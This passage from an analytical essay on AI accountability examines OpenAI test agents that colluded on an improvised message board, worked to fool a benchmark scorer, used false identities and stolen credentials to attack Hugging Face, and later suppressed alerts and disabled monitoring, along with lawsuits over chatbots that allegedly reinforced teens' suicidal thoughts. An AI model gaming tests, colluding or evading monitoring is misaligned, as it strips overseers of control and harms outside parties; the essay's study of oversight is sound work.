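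The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage far from the mass harm the law is meant to address. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists the kinds of conduct that could lead to such harm, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the July attack involved both. It lacked scale, but an incident that happens to hit a target where little can go wrong may still be evidence of what would happen at a hospital or a power company.

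At a hearing on 10 August, an official said the incident had not met the law's threshold. That reading was defensible, but it came 16 days before the investigators published their findings on falsified records.

### What a report would have contained

Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, the state would have learned very little from the required form. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public announcement in July probably contained more. The office must review developers' reports, but the committee's list of the office's duties includes no power to ask follow-up questions. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

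The developer is also the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, much as New York's employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software. Members of the public may also send in reports, but they rarely know what happens in a company's test environment. Arnold and Llerena point out that the fourth category is circular. A developer has to report only if there was deception and an increased risk, but establishing either often takes an investigation, and states collect incident reports to get that information.

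Three states have reporting laws for frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in exactly the same words as the third state's law, so an incident that one law doesn't cover isn't covered by the others either.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. He said he had worked hard with the governor on a bill the governor would sign, and that he considered the work unfinished. The governor had vetoed Wiener's previous bill on frontier AI, and might well have vetoed SB 53 too if its reporting rule had been stricter. In August, OpenAI itself called on the state to strengthen SB 53.

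A company in OpenAI's position has good reason to want mandatory incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that disclose incidents will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage. They propose that developers report events that are unexpected or that reveal a failure of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would let an agency refine the categories as it learns, and investigate when a short statement isn't enough. To keep the burden reasonable, companies could send an immediate notice and a fuller account later, and combine minor incidents into anonymous periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena also want more information about models that companies use only internally, since these are often the most capable and may run with the fewest safeguards.

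Cruise's case supports the suggestion about detail, since the federal reporting order was specific enough to expose what Cruise left out. Under SB 53's form, a developer could leave out almost anything and still meet the requirement for a short and plain statement.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The fullest independent account of the attack came from people whom OpenAI invited. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, at the end of July. It asked them back in early August, after they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had compiled the data, and again in mid-August, after they noted gaps in their second. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis.

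They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated through an improvised message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks made impossible by mistakes in the benchmark. They worked together on general methods for fooling the scoring program, and some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the others. Transcripts also showed agents joining the attack after recognising that it was outside their assignment.

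Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. Hugging Face had thought they wanted the answers. The agents had assumed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and they spent much of their effort on getting round that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

These are valuable findings, and a regulator without technical staff would have struggled to produce them. But they are almost entirely about what the agents did. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI's report came out on the same day as the one by Wijk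 and colleagues, who had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

Arnold and Llerena had listed the questions that outsiders most wanted answered after the attack. Some were about the agents, such as what incentives the test gave them, and METR's work helped a great deal with these. Others were about OpenAI: how long the breach went on before the company detected it, whether there had been similar incidents that should have served as a warning, whether the test environment was secure enough, and when and how the company meant to resume testing. Most of the questions about OpenAI fell outside the agreed scope.

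The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of Uber had no such limits, and examined the company's management and the state's rules as well as the car's behaviour. If Uber had set the scope, the Board might have had to examine only the software.

OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The two sides negotiated over how to describe the cuts, and the public report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions. The private report had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments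 from OpenAI.

The investigators write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims, and think that bringing researchers into a live investigation, with so much data, set a strong precedent.

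Few auditors admit anything like this, and the admission makes the rest of the report more credible, but a reader still can't tell which sentences were softened or by how much. There is a fair defence of the arrangement. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during an emergency, answered questions, and twice extended the access when the investigators said they needed more. Nobody could have forced it to do this so quickly. This was probably the best arrangement available for learning, which is the first concern after a new kind of failure. However, a reviewer who has to worry about being invited back can't be the only body that judges the company's conduct, and METR did not present itself as one.

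The work also had ordinary limits. The three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

### Letters from legislators and other states

Legislators asked OpenAI for records of the incident. In Bovens's scheme they are a political forum, and they have a strong claim to an account because they write the reporting laws. But they can't force OpenAI to comply unless a committee with the power to compel documents backs their request.

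State attorneys general also began with letters. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August one member, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), went further and announced a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to hand over information. The office accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" while demanding the answers that would show whether this was true. OpenAI could reasonably worry that some of its questioners had already judged it. By then it also faced scrutiny from many states, each of which has its own consumer protection law and can apply it differently.

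### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and he signed a binding agreement with the company at the time, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. An obvious question for Bonta was whether that committee had reviewed the experimental model before the July test, and what it had known about the sandbox.

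California Attorney General Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, and he served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry complied with state law.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Bonta filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes the overall account and says it has engaged constructively with his office.

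If Bonta's description is accurate, he got much less from OpenAI with a subpoena than METR had got in August with no legal power. This is probably because METR wasn't building a case. OpenAI could cut material from METR's public report, but it would have known that anything it gave Bonta might turn up in court. By law, the Transportation Safety Board's accident reports can't be used in suits for damages, which avoids this problem. California has no comparable investigator for AI, so a company is likely to cooperate only through its lawyers with the one forum that can punish it.

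Under legal pressure, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two numbers may be based on different definitions, and an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website is much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But the public had no way of knowing about the larger number.

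### The lawsuit's legal grounds

Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Both cited laws are much older than frontier AI, and neither mentions it.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, lists Bonta's allegations under the law. The alleged unfair practice is developing highly capable models without matching safeguards. The alleged deception includes OpenAI's public statements about its safety and the agents' use of false identities and stolen credentials.

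The last of these is a bold argument because it treats what the agents did as something OpenAI did. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This directly counters what Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

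Some evidence supports the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Ariel Herbert-Voss, its first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen once models could cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. OpenAI may reply that foreseeing a type of problem is different from foreseeing 700 agents attacking a particular company. Thompson's account of responsibility supports Bonta here, because it does not require an executive to have predicted the exact failure. It is unclear whether a Californian judge will apply a similar standard.

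A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. A judge can order the party responsible to end it. The theory suits the state well because it requires neither deaths nor a definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that there is nothing left to end because the attack is over and it has fixed the test environment. The complaint anticipates this argument by stressing later incidents and continuing risks. Some of that material comes from OpenAI itself, and as with New York's bias audits, a company that discloses its own faults becomes easier to sue. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable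 models are harder to supervise.

### What the state wants from the court

Bonta seeks a $2,500 penalty from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants liable, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached.

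He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits may be hard to identify because an experimental model in a test environment earns nothing directly.

The court orders Bonta is seeking could matter most. They would make OpenAI stop the practices he considers unlawful and remove the danger to the public. The strongest order would have a court supervise how OpenAI tests its most capable models and sanction the company if it disobeyed. That would be closer to the conditions California attached to Waymo's permit than anything in SB 53. But the DMV acted within days of Waymo's latest incidents, while the state took four months after the attack on Hugging Face to file a complaint, and a judgement could take years.

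### Whether California has singled OpenAI out

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's work since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards, and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and reports his view that it was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

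Pusateri is right that other companies have the same problem. Four nonprofits filed their own suit in San Francisco that month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of an OpenAI agent getting into an Australian government health database and of an Anthropic model sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It says several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. The nonprofits want court orders rather than money. As private parties, they can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves, a requirement Bonta doesn't face.

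The point is weak as a defence, though. A company doesn't escape liability because its competitors may have broken the same law, and the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large and hit an outside business. The point is stronger as a criticism of policy, because OpenAI's disclosures, its invitation to METR and its answers to investigators all gave the state material to use against it. A competitor that looked less carefully for incidents, or kept what it found to itself, would have given the state much less. But OpenAI's openness wasn't entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

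Requiring every developer to report would reduce this unfairness without sparing OpenAI the lawsuit. Bonta's office can also investigate other developers, and has said it is watching the industry.

### Who has had to answer so far

So far, only the subpoenas have legally required OpenAI to explain anything about the attack, and in California the two sides disagree over how well OpenAI complied. The Office of Emergency Services could not require a report. METR and Redwood Research got a detailed account of the agents by invitation, but learned much less about the people who ran the test.

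No individual has had to answer for the attack. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and "Does 1–100", placeholders that let a plaintiff in California add defendants later, but no executive or engineer. Holding the company accountable rather than individuals makes sense at this stage, because outsiders know little about who approved the test, who was monitoring it, or who saw the warning signs that Bonta alleges. Thompson would want to know these things. If the suit goes ahead, the state's lawyers will be able to question employees under oath, which neither METR nor the emergency office could do.

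On 22 November Bonta wrote in his newsletter that he had sued OpenAI "to hold it accountable" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). By early December the court did not appear to have held a hearing or ruled on any part of the case, and OpenAI did not appear to have filed its answer.

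## Deaths linked to chatbots and what courts can demand

An elected official had to decide to bring California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, but people who have been harmed can sue on their own. Since 2024, a growing number of parents have sued chatbot companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, after their teenage children had long conversations with the companies' products and died by suicide. No family appears to have won a verdict by early December 2026, but the suits have required the companies to respond to detailed allegations about what they knew.

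### What a court adds to an evaluation

A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous replies can publish the result but usually can't sue over it. American courts generally require standing, meaning the plaintiff must have suffered a harm the court can remedy. The parents of a child who died normally have standing. A lawsuit lets people like the patients in the hospital example demand a reply, because a company that ignores the suit can lose by default.

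Each side can then demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A judge can penalise a party that refuses. If the plaintiff wins, the judgment specifies who must pay or change their conduct, and the court can enforce it.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's turn towards profit, made a great deal of internal information public. OpenAI's president had to read from his private diary to a jury in May 2026, and a former board member described in court how Altman had dealt with the board. Less than a month later, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quoted both, along with the sworn testimony of the company's former chief scientist. An outside evaluator could have tested OpenAI's models without learning any of this.

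Bereaved families who sue can also face discovery requests. OpenAI's lawyers asked the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, for a list of everyone who had attended his memorial service.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to AI characters, most of them created by users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. She alleged that the company's chatbot was emotionally manipulative, drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

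Garcia also sued Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google. Google had rehired both men a few weeks earlier as part of a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output, but Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. She accepted that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.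 She also let Garcia pursue claims that Google had supplied a component of the app and helped Character.AI do wrong.

The ruling showed other families that similar lawsuits could survive a motion to dismiss. But Conway made no findings about what happened, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 the parties told her they had agreed in principle to settle, and Jones reports that the case was settled and dismissed in October. The terms are not public. No jury decided whether the app's design contributed to Sewell's death, and Jones notes that nobody outside the company knows whether it used his chats to train its models.

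Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so by his definition the defendants were accountable to the court while the case lasted. In November 2025, before the case ended, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, though by then it was also under pressure from regulators and other lawsuits.

### What OpenAI's own system had flagged

Matthew and Maria Raine, Adam's parents, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it for months about his distress. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The Raines allege that the company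 still never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

If those figures are right, the automated evaluation worked hundreds of times and nobody acted on its flags, so a more accurate classifier would have made no difference. The Raines' lawyers can ask OpenAI's employees under oath who decided what a flag should trigger, whether they had considered a teenager in danger, and whether anyone ever looked at the flags.

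The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed the pre-release safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into about a week and relied mainly on single prompts. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model could therefore do well in single-prompt tests and still fail in long conversations like Adam's.

In its defence, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied causing it. The company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, because the terms barred under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards.

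A jury would have to take the first two points seriously. The argument about misuse is weaker. OpenAI knew teenagers used ChatGPT, and if its system flagged Adam's messages, as the Raines allege, the company could have known how he was using it. The misuse argument is also the kind of defence Cooper and colleagues warned about.

No jury appears to have heard the Raines' case by early December 2026. By then, California's courts had grouped many similar suits so that one judge can handle their shared questions. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 such suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* profiles one plaintiff, Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died. He can sue in San Francisco because OpenAI has its headquarters there, so a foreign family may be able to sue a company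 that its own country's regulators can't reach.

### Florida's ten claims against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint has ten counts, which rest on five kinds of legal theory.

| Theory | Counts | What Florida alleges |
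|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices | 4 | OpenAI and Altman marketed a dangerous product as safe, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' verified consent |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | They tested ChatGPT inadequately and ignored warnings from the company's own scientists |
| Strict product liability | 2 | ChatGPT's design was defective, and they failed to warn users of its dangers |
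| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" |
| Public nuisance | 1 | ChatGPT harms public health in Florida |

Florida's four counts on business practices have an advantage over a family's claim because the state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. To show deception, it has to prove that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. It would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death to win damages for it. Each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, four times the penalty in California's suit over the Hugging Face attack.

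A violation is wilful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so a company's own tests can become evidence against it. The Florida Attorney General quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which disclosed that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. Florida argues that OpenAI has therefore known of the danger for years. This may discourage companies from publishing awkward results, as New York's bias audits do. But disclosing a danger doesn't settle whether a company did enough about it, and it is reasonable for a court to consider that question.

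### Why Florida named the chief executive

Altman is a defendant in nine of the ten counts, all except fraud. Suing only OpenAI would have been simpler, but any damages would then have come from a company that the complaint values at more than $850 billion. Naming Altman puts his own money at risk, unless OpenAI or an insurer covers him, and lets the court judge his conduct separately from the company's.

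Under American law, executives are generally liable for wrongs in which they personally took part. Running a company doesn't by itself make them liable. Some of Florida's allegations against Altman are broad, such as the claim that he "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the harmful behaviour. That is close to hierarchical accountability. It would apply to almost any chief executive and reveals little about what Altman did.

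Other allegations are specific enough to test. Florida says that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google release by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. It also says that when safety staff demanded more time, "Altman personally overruled them." This is the kind of individual accountability Thompson favours. The staff can testify about whether they asked for more time and what Altman told them. Florida's account needs that testimony because much of it comes from magazine and newspaper reports.

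Even if Altman did overrule them, Florida would still have to connect his decision to the harm. It would help to show that a longer test would have uncovered the problem and that OpenAI would then have fixed it. The complaint makes this connection badly in one passage, which says that GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, had a flattering manner that OpenAI later admitted "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about an update OpenAI released two weeks after Adam died.

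OpenAI's board had already tried to hold Altman to account. It dismissed him in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, but he was back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI's staff can't overrule a court by threatening to leave. The departing directors insisted on an independent investigation, but according to press reports that Florida cites, the investigators never wrote a report.

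Personal liability can also be too narrow. Florida's complaint names no executive other than Altman, and a verdict against him might satisfy the public while the people who designed the features Florida objects to go unexamined. Garcia sued the founders of Character.AI and the Raines also sued Altman, so lawyers for families seem to share Florida's view that suing the company alone is not enough.

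### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately in their own states' courts, but share outside lawyers and filed complaints that are identical in large parts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, while its products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse it of making its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them. Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents.

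With Florida, courts in nine states may now consider much the same claims. OpenAI faces the problem of many eyes, since it could win in eight states and still have to change its product because of the ninth. The states gain several chances to obtain documents and a favourable ruling, but the rulings may contradict each other, which would leave other chatbot companies unsure what the law requires of them.

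### Proving cause, and deciding what counts as a product

A test can measure how often a chatbot responds badly to people in distress. A family suing for negligence has the harder task of showing that the company's carelessness was a substantial cause of one person's death. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and courts traditionally treated it as the person's own act, for which others were not liable. This is why OpenAI relies on Adam Raine's earlier difficulties. The Raines have to persuade a jury that better safeguards would probably have made a difference, but they don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause.

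The link is weaker still when a user harms someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida had a separate criminal investigation under way in June, which prosecutors had opened after reading the gunman's chats with ChatGPT.

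Plaintiffs want courts to treat chatbots as products because manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products. Florida argues that ChatGPT's design is defective because ordinary users wouldn't expect it to suggest self-harm, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have built a useful chatbot without the harmful features. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service instead, these strict liability claims would probably fail and the plaintiffs would have to prove fault.

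In Garcia's case, Conway compromised by separating an app's design from the ideas in its conversations. An age check is clearly design, because it has nothing to do with what the chatbot writes, but a flattering manner is much harder to classify. OpenAI shaped that manner through training, so it looks like a design choice, but users encounter it only as words. A court that protects the words as speech could also protect the design, and appeal courts may need years to settle the question.

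### Years of delay and private settlements

Garcia's case lasted about two years without reaching trial. By the time Florida sued over GPT-4o, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, so a judgment about the older model might have little relevance to the models people now use. A court order about the company's practices would stay relevant longer than one about a particular model, because it could cover how OpenAI tests its next release and what it does when its system flags a message.

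Settling can be the right choice for a grieving family, because it spares them the risk of losing and a trial about their child's last months. But it usually keeps the company's documents out of public view, and other parents and legislators need that evidence. Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family had the same drawback. The states' suits may help, since an attorney general has less reason than a family to accept money in exchange for silence. States can also settle, however, as several did in August to end their long dispute with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

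### Character.AI files for bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were therefore part of the reason, but the company had also struggled to earn money.

The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. A family that has not settled can claim a share of whatever money there is, along with the company's other creditors, but lenders with security over its assets are paid first. State enforcement suits can usually continue, but the states can't collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. No one has to decide whether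 the company wronged the family unless someone disputes the family's claim and there is enough money to make the dispute worthwhile.

The company is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In principle, the buyer gets the app, the brand and the AI models without the debts from past harm. The company announced two winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered more than $32 million for the platform. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. Together, the bids are about 2% of what Google paid in 2024. The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

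The chatbots could therefore continue operating under a new owner while the company accountable for them disappears. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general warned the court on 14 October of "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would have to address. On 20 November, as Jones describes, they asked the judge to keep sensitive data and the models trained on it out of the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

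Destroying a model is an unusual consequence because it works even when the company is gone. Jones wants the court to wait until someone has examined how Character.AI built its models. She says the company told its proposed buyer it kept records of where the training data came from and which consents covered it. The company has promised not to transfer the accounts or data of under-18s, but deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

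The bankruptcy court is an awkward forum for this because its main task is to get creditors as much money as it can, and a sale without the models would bring in less. Some of those creditors may be bereaved families, so protecting other children's data could reduce the families' compensation.

### What remains of the claims against Google

Garcia's claims against Google ended when her case was settled. Google and Character.AI had agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several other families' suits, so no jury has tested Conway's theory that Google could be liable for supplying a component.

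Families who have not settled can still try to hold Google and the two founders liable, because a bankruptcy normally protects only the company that files, and none of them has filed. Google has said that it and Character.AI were separate companies and that it had no part in designing or managing the app's models. A plaintiff would have to show otherwise, or show that Google knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong. Showing that Google hired the founders and paid for the technology would not be enough on its own, particularly for harm that happened before the deal. Google could easily pay a judgment, but much of the evidence about how the app was designed belongs to Character.AI, which expects to sell almost everything it has by the end of December.

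## Whom each instrument binds and where the gaps lie

After a death, the family can use an American court to make a company hand over documents, and may win damages. Regulators, auditors and inquiries can step in earlier or on behalf of more people, though most lack some power that a court has. In the cases so far, the people who asked the best questions often couldn't punish anyone, and the people who faced consequences had often made none of the important decisions.

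| Instrument | Actor bound | Forum | Power to question | Power to punish | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Robodebt debts | The welfare department | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Yes, but some questions went unanswered | It could cancel one debt at a time | Nobody in the department |
| Royal Commission into Robodebt | Ministers and officials | The commissioner | Yes, under compulsion | None, only referrals | Taxpayers, and some officials through later findings |
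| Dutch childcare benefits inquiry | Ministers and officials | Parliament | Yes | It could remove the government | All the ministers together |
| New York's bias audits | Employers | The city's consumer and worker agency | Rarely used | Fines for a missing audit or notice | Nobody, for a biased result |
| Digital Services Act audits | Large platforms | European Commission | Yes | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | X, in a case that no audit started |
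| Investigation of Uber's crash | Uber, its operator and state officials | National Transportation Safety Board | Yes, by subpoena | None | The operator, in a criminal court |
| Crash reports and driving permits | Cruise and Waymo | Federal and Californian road regulators | Yes | Penalties and loss of the permit | The companies, and executives whom Cruise dismissed |
| METR's reviews | Anthropic and OpenAI, by choice | METR | As far as the company agrees | None | Nobody |
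| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's attorney general | Yes, in an investigation | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | Nobody so far |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | European Commission | Yes | Fines, or withdrawal of a model | Nobody known so far |
| California's Hugging Face lawsuit | OpenAI | A state court | Yes, under oath | Penalties and court orders | Undecided |
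| Families' chatbot lawsuits | Companies, and some founders and executives | Courts | Yes, under oath | Damages and court orders | Companies that settled |

### Five ways for accountability to fail

Sometimes there is no forum. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, no outside body had the right to demand an explanation. Anthropic published its reasons voluntarily.

In other cases a reviewer exists but can't compel evidence. METR learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents because OpenAI gave it access, but this also let OpenAI decide which events METR studied. Such a reviewer also has to consider whether it will be invited back, as METR admitted it had done while drafting.

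A forum can also judge correctly and still be unable to act. The tribunal that heard Robodebt cases mostly applied the law correctly, but each ruling settled only one person's debt.

New York's hiring law has a different fault, because it places the duty on employers, who don't control the system. An employer can stop using a biased tool, but only the vendor can repair it, and the vendor may depend on a model that another company can change without the vendor's consent.

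Lastly, the people who made a decision can avoid its consequences. The courts punished Uber's operator, but the managers who had left her alone in the car never had to explain that choice to a judge.

It matters which of these has gone wrong, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A power to seize documents would have helped METR a lot, but it would hardly have helped the Robodebt tribunal, which already knew that the debts were unlawful.

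### Many hands or legal choices

The problem of many hands explains only two of the five failures, although every case involved a large organisation. If one person had built, tested, approved and operated each system, the Arizona court would have punished the right person, and New York's duty would have fallen on someone who could repair the tool. But a sole owner of Anthropic could still have dropped the promise without answering to anyone, and a sole owner of OpenAI could still have limited what METR saw. A welfare department with one employee could still have cancelled one debt and pursued all the others.

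The number of people involved explains at most two of the five failures. The other three result from the powers lawmakers gave, or didn't give, the forum. Legislators' actions before and after the scandals support this. Australia changed its tribunal's rules after Robodebt without reducing the number of officials who handle a welfare claim. California's legislature narrowed the incidents SB 53 covers because opponents objected to the broader version.

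The limits on these instruments are not always a free choice. New York City has no authority over vendors elsewhere, and California's governor might have vetoed a stricter SB 53. Some limits also have good reasons. A tribunal that decides one case at a time is quick and cheap for the person who appeals, and few people would want every reviewer to have the power to close a business.

Better drafting may not, however, solve one version of the problem of many hands. Bovens, Schillemans and ’t Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, warn that when several organisations produce something together, it can be hard to tell who is the actor and who is the forum, and the roles can change from one project to the next. This already happens to some extent in AI. An employer rents a tool from a vendor, which rents a model from a developer, and each can say that the others know more. METR reviews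 developers and also gives technical help to the European office that supervises them.

### Three purposes and a way to test for them

Many safety experts would object that looking for someone to punish is dangerous. People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, so outsiders learn less and the same accident happens again. If so, tests and reviews may work better when they carry no consequences.

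Whether this is right depends on the purpose of the forum. Bovens's three purposes were democratic control, the prevention of abuse (which he calls constitutional) and learning. The 2008 article turns them into an assessment tool, which asks different questions about the same arrangement for each purpose. In simplified form:

| | Democratic | Constitutional | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
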